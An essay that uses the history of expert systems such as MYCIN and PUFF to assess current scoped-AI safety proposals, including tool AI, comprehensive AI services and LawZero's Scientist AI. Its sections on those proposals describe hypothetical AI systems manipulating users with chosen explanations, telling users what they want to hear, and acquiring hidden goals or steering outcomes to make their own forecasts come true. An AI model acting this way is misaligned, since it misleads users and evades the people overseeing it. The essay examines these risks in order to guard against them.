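# What the rise and fall of expert systems teaches about scoped AI as a safer alternative

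## What was an expert system, and what is scoped AI?

An expert system is a computer program that uses hand-written rules about one subject to give advice or make decisions on one kind of problem. Researchers at Stanford University built the earliest ones in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and medicine. Large companies adopted them in the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s most investors and researchers had moved on. Scoped AI is a current idea for AI that its developers deliberately limit in the subjects it handles, how far it acts without a person, or what it can access, usually in the hope of making it safer. Expert systems were limited in roughly the same ways, and businesses paid for them for over a decade, so their history is evidence about the drawbacks of such limits and how long they last.

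### The parts of an expert system

MYCIN is the best-documented example. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford began building it in 1972 to advise physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, its builders' account, divides an expert system into two main parts, a knowledge base that holds the facts and rules of the subject and an inference engine that applies those rules to the facts of a particular case. MYCIN's knowledge base consisted mostly of if-then statements, about 200 in the first version and almost 500 by 1978. The engine, in principle, contained no medical knowledge. The builders wanted this separation so that a doctor could read, criticise and correct the rules one at a time without changing the rest of the program.

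The knowledge engineer's job is to get the rules out of the expert. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who popularised the term, described the process in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). The engineer works through many specific cases with an expert, turns the expert's judgments into rules, runs the program, shows the expert where it goes wrong, and repeats. Feigenbaum gives the example of PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers used 100 patient cases to draw 55 rules out of one lung specialist in San Francisco. No medical textbook contained those rules. The work took under 50 hours of contact with the expert and under 20 person-weeks of engineering.

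PUFF was built quickly partly because its engineers didn't have to write an inference engine. They took a copy of MYCIN, deleted the rules about infections, and put in rules about lungs. An engine with its rules removed is called a shell, and in the 1980s several companies sold shells for customers to fill with their own rules. The idea goes back to the autumn of 1974, when William van Melle, a member of the MYCIN project, tested whether the medical knowledge could be cleanly separated from the engine. He wrote fifteen rules from a 1975 Pontiac service manual for finding faults in a car's horn circuit, and the engine ran them. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* acknowledges that this was an easy test. Every horn rule was certain, so most of MYCIN's machinery for weighing evidence went unused, and the exercise revealed several places where the engine's code contained medical terms. The result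 still encouraged the group to build a general version, EMYCIN, short for "essential MYCIN".

### A chain of rules, worked through

One rule that van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, presents as typical comes out like this in plain English:

> If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory dye test), and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.

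Suppose a laboratory grows an unidentified bacterium from a patient's blood sample and reports those three properties. The expert system then applies three rules to get from these findings to a list of drugs.

1. The rule above fires and records the organism as bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.6.
2. Another rule holds that an organism needs treatment if the infection is known, the organism's identity is known, and the organism is causing significant disease. MYCIN counted a value as known once its certainty passed 0.2, so 0.6 is enough. Blood is normally sterile, and further rules take a bacterium found there as probably significant. The program concludes that this organism needs treatment.
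3. A third rule lists the drugs for bacteroides: clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99 each, erythromycin at 0.57, and two weaker candidates. These figures are the chances that a sample of the bacterium at Stanford's hospital would respond to the drug in the laboratory. A separate routine then checks the leading drug for reasons not to give it to this patient.

Reasoning from facts to a conclusion, as in this example, is called forward chaining. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which works in the other direction. It started with a goal, such as determining whether there was an organism that needed treatment, and found the rules that could settle it. It then worked backward through the conditions of those rules until it reached a fact that no rule could supply, and asked the physician for it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains that this kept the questions relevant,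 because the program stopped pursuing a branch once one of its conditions had failed. It also made the questions easy to explain. A physician who typed WHY saw the rule that had prompted the question, and could keep typing it to follow the chain of rules back to the goal.

MYCIN's rules only connect signs with diseases and diseases with drugs. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it, and that most of its chains of reasoning were short.

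The decimals in these rules are certainty factors. The doctors who supplied MYCIN's knowledge kept using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", and plain true-or-false rules could not express that uncertainty. So each rule and each stored value got a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The engine first weakened any conclusion that rested on uncertain conditions, by multiplying the rule's own certainty factor by that of its least certain condition. If the physician is only 0.8 sure that the organism is rod-shaped, and certain of the other two properties, the bacteroides rule yields 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 instead of 0.6.

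The other operation handled two rules that support the same conclusion. If one gives it a certainty of a and the other b, both positive, the combined figure is

CF = a + b(1 − a)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between its figure and full certainty, and the second rule closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the total can approach 1 but never pass it.

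The combined certainty approaches 1 quickly, however. Five separate rules at 0.3 each combine to 0.83, and ten combine to 0.97. MYCIN's builders acknowledge this in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, and say that the formula would need damping in some subjects, though it caused no serious trouble in theirs. They also concede that the figures are not pure probabilities. The rule about burned patients, for instance, gives extra weight to pseudomonas because that bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the number combines how likely the infection is with how bad it would be to miss it. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) later showed that the original definition of the factors contradicts the formulas that combine them. The builders had seen many of the theoretical problems by 1976, but kept the scheme largely because the program's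 advice was good. That was a reasonable engineering decision, but it left the numbers with no firm meaning outside the subject in which the team had tried them.

### From general problem solvers to narrow knowledge

Much early AI research looked for general methods of reasoning that would work on any problem. The best-known effort was Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's attempt at a general-purpose problem solver. In 1965 the Stanford group took the opposite approach and began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks a compound into fragments and measures them. DENDRAL contained a lot of chemistry and little that anyone would call a theory of intelligence. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1967 people usually said it sounded like good chemistry but asked what it had to do with AI.

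Ten years later Feigenbaum's side had largely won. He and his DENDRAL colleagues had first published their argument in 1971. People are the best general problem solvers known, they argued, but are impressive only in the areas where they have specialised. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. They concluded that expert performance must come mainly from specific knowledge, and only secondarily from the power of the reasoning method. Programs, as Feigenbaum put it, must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor." By 1977 Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert were describing a change of paradigm across the field, from searching for a few powerful techniques to working out how to store large amounts of knowledge in a usable form.

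PUFF is fair evidence for this view. It reused an existing inference engine with a simple method, so nearly all of its competence must have come from its 55 rules. On 150 cases not used in building it, its diagnoses agreed with an expert's between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly one counted a match. But Feigenbaum was defending his own laboratory's programme, and he offered the claim as a hypothesis drawn from experience. The programs he drew on all did narrow tasks that their builders had picked as suitable. They can show that specific knowledge is enough for a narrow task, but they are poor evidence on whether some other method might one day produce broad competence, since nobody in the group was trying to produce it.

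Because an expert system's performance came from its knowledge, and people had to write that knowledge down rule by rule, builders who wanted good performance picked small subjects. Bobrow and colleagues, writing near the height of the boom, thought that the word "expert" implied narrow specialisation as well as competence, and that a system often succeeded because of its narrow focus.

### Three ways to limit a system

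"Narrow" can mean several things, and arguments about scoped AI go wrong when people confuse them. A domain limit restricts which subjects or tasks a system is competent in. An autonomy limit restricts how far it pursues goals or acts without a person's decision. An access limit restricts which data, tools and accounts it can reach.

Each of these limits can exist without the others. An aircraft's autopilot has a tight domain limit but a loose autonomy limit, because it does only one job but does it without asking for approval. A general model (one trained on broad data and usable for many unrelated tasks) that only answers questions in a chat window has almost no domain limit but a strict autonomy limit. If a company gives that model access to its email and payment accounts, the access limit is gone too, even if a person still approves every step. A developer who promises "narrow AI" may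 be offering any one of these limits, and they guard against different things. A domain limit restricts what the system is able to do, whereas an access limit restricts which accounts, data and tools it can use without reducing its abilities.

MYCIN had all three. It covered only certain infections. It gave advice, and a physician then had to decide whether to prescribe what it recommended. The sample consultation that van Melle prints ends with a named antibiotic, a dose and a schedule. The program's only information about a patient was what the physician typed in during a session of about fifty questions.

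Safety had little to do with most of these limits. The Stanford team first planned a program that would watch physicians' prescriptions and issue warnings unprompted. It would have had to read from three hospital computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a typed consultation was appealing partly because it avoided the difficulty of linking those machines. The access limit that resulted also tightened the autonomy limit, because a program with no connection to the pharmacy cannot order a drug. The domain limit was also involuntary. Bobrow and colleagues describe research programs that reasoned from general principles, with the ultimate goal of working across subjects, and report that these were usually too slow for any large practical use.

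The limit on autonomy was partly a design choice. MYCIN's designers modelled it on a human consultant and wanted it to justify its advice to physicians instead of simply printing orders. They would probably have kept a doctor in charge even if the technology had allowed more autonomy. On the whole, though, expert systems stayed within their limits because nobody could build broader ones, so nobody had to enforce those limits. Developers who scope an AI system today are usually restricting one that could do more, so somebody has to keep choosing to maintain the limit and give up the extra capability.

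### The rise and fall in outline

DENDRAL began in 1965 and MYCIN in 1972. In 1978 the Digital Equipment Corporation started working with Carnegie Mellon University on R1, later XCON, which checked and completed customers' computer orders and became the standard example of commercial success. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates that companies were investing around $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985. Start-ups such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp sold shells and consulting, and other firms sold Lisp machines, workstations designed for the programming language most AI researchers used. Then buyers found the systems brittle and expensive to maintain, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the special hardware. Senator dates the resulting "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

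## What do today's proposals for scoped AI ask for, and why should it be safer?

MYCIN was limited in its domain, autonomy and access. Current proposals for scoped AI adopt only some of those limits, and two of the best known don't limit the domain. The reasons narrow expert systems failed may therefore have little bearing on those two, so it matters what each proposal would restrict.

### Tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

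In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of very advanced AI. As he understood it, the institute expected such an AI to be an agent that maximised some measure of value, and wanted to make sure the measure was a good one. Karnofsky thought a tool would be much safer. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then take it or ask for another. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, because the program isn't designed to maximise anything through what the driver does next.

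Karnofsky wrote out the difference between an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely results and the alternatives. Programmers can choose the tool version whenever they can separate the calculation from what follows, which Karnofsky believed was possible for nearly all the software of the time.

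Karnofsky's proposal mainly limits the tool's autonomy. The tool he had in mind was generally intelligent, and good enough at research to help people work out how to build a safe agent. He also restricted its data, but expected to relax that restriction with experience. The tool would ask before collecting more data, and people could stop reviewing some steps once they had proved reliable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied within months. He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was simple or obviously safe. His main objection concerned how the tool displays its answer. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, which nobody can read. A tool that plans far better than its users therefore needs a rule for choosing what to tell them. Yudkowsky argued that an instruction like "just show the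 user the plan" sounds harmless only because it leaves this rule out. A rule that favours whatever explanation leads to the best outcome may select a false one, and a rule that favours whatever leaves the user happiest rewards manipulation.

He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. A car applies stability control without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that require their input, but most code acts without it, because getting it takes too much time or effort or adds too little.

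A later forum post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, said both sides were "fairly wrong" because AI had become more general than the tool camp expected, yet remained "extremely non-agentic". The second claim is now out of date. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals.

Yudkowsky's worry about explanations has held up better. Karnofsky assumed that programmers would write the display step. Chat model developers instead train the model to produce the whole answer, partly based on what people approve of, so there is no separate display step to inspect. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training models to please leads to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A chat model that only answers questions is a tool by Karnofsky's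 definition, but it can still mislead people in roughly the way Yudkowsky described.

### Services, combinations and domains

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed replacing the single general agent with many separate services. He described this approach, comprehensive AI services, in a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Each service would do one kind of task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and would deliver a bounded result within limits on time and resources. Together the services could eventually do anything people wanted, including developing new services. AI could then speed up its own development without any single system having both broad competence and long-term goals.

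Drexler's domain limit applies to each service but not to the collection, which can be as general as anyone wants to make it. This leaves a gap in the safety argument, because a chain of narrow services may behave much like an agent if one plans, another buys and a third checks the results. Someone therefore has to limit how the services connect as well as what each one does.

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asks developers not to build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. The chapter *Engineering the future* lists some of the least worrying kinds of AI: a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general only) and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program (capable but narrow). Systems with two of the properties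 are more useful and riskier, and would take serious effort to manage. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but not unpredictable like a pet tiger.

The test lets developers choose which property to give up. A superhuman system for one branch of physics could pass, and so could a general question-answerer that never acts. A general and autonomous system that isn't very capable could also pass, so capability is a separate limit from domain, autonomy and access. Where a system has some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee on what it can do, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proofs, written with AI's help, will eventually supply such guarantees for properties like a working off switch. His answer to whether people could manage powerful tools even then is "a clear...maybe".

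Microsoft's proposal has the most commercial backing but is also the vaguest. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team at the company. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he described its aim as very advanced AI that would "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on its autonomy. He argued that separate superintelligences for different fields would be easier to align and contain than one unbounded system.

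Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's program reached 85% on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges, where he puts the best human doctors at about 20%. That shows how capable a system focused on one field can be, but not that it is easier to contain, and Suleyman offers little argument for that beyond the focus itself. The domain limit is also loose. The first application he lists is an AI companion for everyone, to help with learning, getting things done and feeling supported, and it's hard to think of a subject outside that.

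### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Scientist AI as an alternative to general-purpose agents. A later overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the ways a system can affect the world. The design restricts goal-directedness and affordances but not intelligence.

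The core of the system is a program called the Predictor. A user gives it a statement on any subject, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. For LawZero's example, "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the Predictor might return 0.05. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer and handles anything that resembles an action, such as running a search. The designers want any goal-seeking to happen in that code, where people can read and audit it.

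In July 2026 LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal safety case for the Predictor. It addresses implicit agency, their term for goals that nobody specified and that may not show in a system's answers. They suspect that ordinary language models pick up such goals when they learn to continue text written by people, who have drives of their own, and again when developers reward them for answers that people like. The safety case is meant to rule out goals arising in either way.

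Before training, a sorting process labels every record in the data to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". It counts direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and records everything else as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time. If a flat-earth website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the process records only that the website stated it.

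The Predictor still has to learn about the claims themselves, so whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, training makes "X is true" one of the possible explanations, and the Predictor must give it a probability. A single fact about the world can explain thousands of records by different authors in different languages. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to explain the data mainly through such facts. A user can then ask it whether X is true, whereas an ordinary language model mostly reproduces what a person would write about X. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give each statement after starting from neutral assumptions and taking in all the data.

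**Consequence invariance** means that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens after people receive its answers. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts Brazil's results. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Training a system on how its published forecasts turn out would reward the same trick, whereas training it on a fixed set of past records would not, because its forecasts can't change them. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, but its training never favours one effect over another.

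The formal definition of consequence invariance relies on symmetry. Future events can be rearranged in a way that changes neither the past nor the starting probabilities, such as by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its rearranged twin identically. A reward for bringing about heads fails this test because it scores one twin higher than the other.

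This protection is partial. In one worked example, a number moves up or down at random, and the published forecasts nudge it. The symmetry between up and down rules out a Predictor that steers the number towards 5 from every starting point, but not one that steers it towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold applies a guardrail. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a designated harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld. If release would raise the probability too much, the scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction.

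**The main result.** Training involves randomness, so it could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor as one that would raise the odds of the designated harm past a set threshold even with the guardrail in place, compared with never answering anything. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities. The theorem then holds at every step of training:

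chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Suppose at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. Then the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

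The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that C and R are small. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users through 100 crucial exchanges with each. For the harm to occur, a guardrail would have to misjudge every exchange. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

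They present that figure as an illustration and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The real value of R could be far larger. One flaw, such as a general tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and R would then be closer to the share of Predictors with that flaw. They also concede in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may no longer be rare if the harmful errors line up with the ways Predictors most easily vary. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but they can't establish on their own that R is small.

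### What the safety case assumes and leaves out

The case rests on several further assumptions:

- The training data and starting assumptions are neutral, and nobody has chosen them to push the Predictor's answers towards a particular outcome.
- The Predictor understands statements in the sense that the user intends.
- Withholding an answer is the safe choice. In a setting where silence is itself risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis.
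- An ideal reasoner behind the same guardrail would be safe overall. Many releases could each be acceptable and still add up to serious harm.

Some of these can be tested, but parts of the system remain unspecified. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting process must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

They also say that the case excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, dangers that the training data don't reveal, hostile queries, several Predictors interacting, and agents built on top of a Predictor. The Predictor may also contain information that it can't put into words. This is part of a known problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio says in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that the design doesn't fully solve it. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), fairly describes the result as a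 formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The most serious published objection appeared a month before the safety case and applies to question-answering systems in general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a system answering questions in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are text. Even if the system's only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer users towards questions that are easier to answer.

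Consequence invariance is meant to address this problem. The Predictor's training scores it only on how well it matches the ideal probabilities given fixed data, never on future errors. The objection therefore applies fully to a system that developers keep adjusting based on how its forecasts turned out, but much less to one they train once on past records. The condition is demanding, though, because it also forbids choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well they did in use. A company that released two versions and kept the one its customers preferred would violate it, and companies routinely do this.

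Critics quoted by Wiblin also raise practical doubts. They think the approach may prove less solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, while a full-scale model would cost billions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent checks and operational controls around it. Bengio no longer sees the lack of agency as permanent. He told Wiblin that the Predictor would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. He then plans to build an agent from it by asking it which action would most probably achieve a user's goal safely. He expects similar guarantees to hold for the agent, but the July theorem doesn't provide them.

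### The limits compared

| Proposal | Domain limit | Autonomy limit | Access limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Karnofsky) | None | Strict: displays options and a person acts | Fixed data at first, more with approval |
| Comprehensive AI services (Drexler) | Strict for each service, none for the whole | Bounded tasks and times | Bounded resources for each service |
| Three-property test (Aguirre) | One way to pass | Another way to pass | Not part of the test |
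| Humanist superintelligence (Suleyman) | A tendency, with broad exceptions | Promised, without detail | Not specified |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | None | Strict for the Predictor | The Predictor only returns probabilities; the scaffold may use tools |

Despite these differences, the proposals share most of a safety argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is likely to cause a catastrophe of its own accord only if it combines broad competence, goals that it pursues without a person deciding, and the means to affect the world.
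2. A scoped system lacks at least one of these.
3. The limit holds in use, because the system can't get around it and nobody removes it.
4. So a scoped system is much less likely to cause a catastrophe of its own accord.

The argument covers only what a system does by itself. Aguirre accepts that people could use tools for fraud, mass persuasion or weapons, and wants separate rules for that. Premise 1 is also weaker for narrow systems than for passive ones. A program that controls a power grid can do great damage without knowledge of other subjects, and Aguirre's warning about systems with two of his three properties reflects this risk.

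Most of the technical work supports premise 2. Karnofsky's two instruction sets and Bengio's theorem both try to show that a very capable system can lack goals of its own. Premise 3 gets much less attention, though it depends on people as well as on the design. Aguirre and Suleyman try to support it by arguing that scoped AI would deliver nearly all the benefits of unrestricted AI. If they're wrong, developers and customers will have a strong motive to remove the limits.

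Expert systems are useful evidence on premise 3 because people built them, paid for them and then mostly stopped using them. But this evidence bears mainly on proposals with the same kind of limit. MYCIN's engine could not diagnose a faulty car horn until van Melle gave it new rules, a difficulty that comes from a domain limit. Scientist AI would learn from data on every subject, so its safety and usefulness could depend on things unrelated to a small store of knowledge. The failure of expert systems outside their subjects therefore counts against Drexler's individual services and Suleyman's medical system far more than against Scientist AI or Karnofsky's tool.

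Physicians had to do the typing and ordering for MYCIN because its access and autonomy were limited, and broader medical knowledge would not have changed that. This extra work is the part of the expert-systems record most relevant to the proposals of Karnofsky and Bengio, whose systems could know almost everything and still leave the work to a person. Only some of the history applies even to proposals that do limit the domain. Drexler's services could learn from data, so their builders might avoid the expense of interviewing experts but still produce systems that fail on unfamiliar cases.

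## Why was expert knowledge so hard to put into rules?

Most builders of expert systems had to get the systems' knowledge from people. In 1977, Feigenbaum called this the bottleneck problem of applied AI. It became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, meaning the slowness and cost of getting expert knowledge into a form a program can use.

The Stanford group had run into this problem with DENDRAL. The first version stored the atomic weight of carbon inside the program's code, so adding a new element or isotope meant rewriting the code. Keeping the facts and rules in a separate knowledge base made that rewriting unnecessary. It made the work easier, but "not to the extent we had hoped", MYCIN's builders wrote in *Knowledge Engineering*.

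### Where the time went

Typing in a rule was quick. In a sample MYCIN session from 1974, a knowledge engineer enters four conditions in near-English: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it grows without oxygen, it came from the blood, and it probably entered through the gut. When prompted, the engineer rates the certainty of the conclusion "bacteroides" as 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. The program then prints the rule back for approval, with "gram-negative rod" split into two conditions.

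Most of the time went on working out what to type and whether it was right:

1. **Interview.** The engineer and the expert had to agree on the main concepts of the subject and how they related. MYCIN's builders thought this was the hardest part. The engineer knew little about the subject, and the vocabulary that experts use with novices is often too crude for expert work.
2. **Draft rules.** The engineer turned the expert's advice into rules. Some of it was of a kind the program couldn't yet handle, so the engineers had to change the code first. Much of the MYCIN team's time went on this, especially in the early years.
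3. **Old cases.** The engineer ran the revised program on earlier cases to see if its advice had changed. The team eventually built a library of cases that it could run overnight.
4. **Correction.** If an old case now came out wrong, the engineer discussed it with the expert and they revised the rules.
5. **New cases.** The expert tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and the process started again. It ended when the expert had tried a substantial number without finding a problem.

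Every round used the expert's time, which was usually scarce. Weitz (1990), in *Managing Expert Systems*, points out that companies wanted these systems precisely because their experts were overstretched. He followed a project at a Digital Equipment Corporation repair centre in the Netherlands to build a program for diagnosing faulty circuit boards. There were over 500 types of board, each with 150 to 250 components, and the diagnostic procedure could differ between types. The plan allowed about six months to train two engineers in the technique, define the task and build a demonstration version.

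Weitz estimated that moving a large system from prototype to regular use took person-years of work. PUFF took less than half a person-year, but it had only 55 rules and used a ready-made engine. Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand, has taken about 2,000 person-years. Most commercial projects fell between these two, and the difference in effort helps explain why builders preferred small subjects.

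### Why experts could not simply write the rules

Experts struggle to put much of what they know into words. Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, tested whether this got worse on harder tasks. He reports in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) that it did, and that experts reached the limit of what they could explain surprisingly early. He also observed that experts mostly train apprentices with a graded series of examples and seldom recite rules.

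Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney noticed something similar while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Kang, Preston and Compton, reports that experts never explained how they had reached a judgment. Instead, they gave reasons why it was correct, and those reasons depended on the context in which someone asked. A rule taken from an interview could therefore be right for the case under discussion and wrong for others.

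Experts also disagreed. Weitz warns that they may differ on what counts as a right answer, which makes a system hard to write and to test. PUFF's engineers avoided the problem by relying on one specialist, but its rules then reflected that specialist's opinions. Sometimes outcomes can settle a disagreement. Michie describes a student who built two versions of a program for forecasting the Dow Jones index, one from a professional forecaster's past predictions and the other from what the index actually did. A physician's choice of treatment is harder to check this way, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on a different drug.

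Finally, the rules affected one another. MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the rest, and the 1974 example shows why this didn't always work. Any patient who meets the new rule's conditions also meets those of the more general bacteroides rule, which has a certainty of 0.6. With both rules in the knowledge base, MYCIN's formula combines that 0.6 with the new rule's 0.9 to give 0.96. An expert who wants the total to be 0.9 has to know about the general rule, understand the formula, and enter 0.75 for the new rule.

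EMYCIN, the general version of MYCIN's engine, warned the expert about such overlaps and about pairs of rules that contradicted each other. But it compared rules only two at a time, so someone still had to run test cases to find problems that arose from longer chains of rules.

### The Dreyfus critique

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an engineering professor there, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that expertise doesn't consist of following rules at all. A beginner follows explicit rules, as when a learner driver changes gear at a set speed. With years of practice, people come to recognise a whole situation as similar to earlier ones and respond without working anything out. A knowledge engineer who presses an expert for rules therefore gets the ones the expert learned as a beginner and no longer uses. The brothers thought a program built from those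 rules might be competent but would not perform like an expert.

As one piece of evidence, they had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at about five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players need little conscious calculation to find good moves, but it doesn't rule out a set of rules that could find the same moves.

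Because of that gap, knowledge engineers could reply that a program only has to reach the expert's answers, by any method. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, cites a system at the drug company Eli Lilly that monitored fermentation tanks. Within a few weeks the plant's expert was satisfied that it drew the same conclusions from the data as he would have, and it took over about 40 hours of his work a month.

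The reply works less well for unfamiliar situations. Gaines argues that people expect an expert to cope with new and changing circumstances and learn from them, not just to repeat a skilled performance. The Lilly system left such situations to people, paging the expert or an assistant whenever it found a problem or its result was uncertain. Gaines concluded that programs could capture human expertise in some fields, but that the large-scale transfer of expertise the industry had hoped for in the 1980s never happened. Judging by this record, the Dreyfuses were too pessimistic about routine expert work but closer to the truth about work that requires adapting to new situations.

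### Better tools, and rules from examples

The Stanford group first tried to speed up the interviews with software. Its TEIRESIAS program let an expert correct MYCIN while working through a particular case. The program summarized what existing rules on each topic usually mentioned, and used the summary to suggest what a new rule might be missing. Its builders judged the experiment highly successful, and much of the code went into EMYCIN. But the infectious-disease specialists never used the whole program routinely. People still had to do the harder job of working out the concepts before the program could help them write and debug rules.

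Michie preferred to skip the interview. He reasoned that if experts teach by example, a program should be able to learn from examples too. In 1978 he set his students at Stanford a hard programming exercise, and Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, decided to try it. Quinlan's solution led to ID3, which turns a set of classified examples into a decision tree. ID3 splits the examples by the attribute that best separates the classes, then repeats this on each group until all the examples in a group belong to one class. Each path through the tree can be read as an if-then rule. Michie's laboratory developed a version that became Expert-Ease, a commercial product for the IBM PC.

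His best evidence came from an earlier project at the University of Illinois, which used a different algorithm to diagnose 19 soybean diseases. The researchers built one set of rules by interviewing Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, and had a program derive another from 307 diagnosed plants. They then tested both on 376 new plants:

| Source of the rules | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Interviews with the expert | 83% |
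| Interviews, after the expert reworked the rules | 93% |
| Derived from examples | Over 99% |

Jacobsen adopted the program's rules as his own reference material. The result is strong evidence that interviews can miss knowledge present in the data. But the Illinois program still depended on plant pathologists to suggest the diseases, and on a list of 35 characteristics to record for each plant. Michie himself knew of no way to decide what to measure except by asking an expert. The method also needs plenty of cases with reliable diagnoses.

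Other groups used induction where such records existed. Kalkanis and Conroy list successful applications in credit card assessment and in routing steel products through a workshop. Bloomfield's *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* uses Expert-Ease as a case study and proposes criteria for choosing suitable subjects. Induction was a good way around the bottleneck for some tasks, but it required well-labelled data in place of an articulate expert.

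### Ripple-down rules

Compton's solution was to have experts judge cases and justify their judgments, which they were already good at. In his method, ripple-down rules, the expert adds a rule whenever the system gets a real case wrong, and nobody tries to collect all the knowledge in advance.

Suppose a laboratory's system has a rule that a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone suggests an underactive thyroid. A report comes up for a patient who has a high level but already takes thyroid hormone, and the pathologist thinks the comment should be that the dose may be too low. The correction goes as follows:

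1. The pathologist enters the right comment.
2. The system retrieves the earlier case that prompted the original rule and lists the differences between the two patients.
3. The pathologist selects the difference that matters, in this case that the new patient takes thyroid hormone.
4. The system attaches the new rule to the old one as an exception. It applies only when the old rule applies and the patient takes thyroid hormone.

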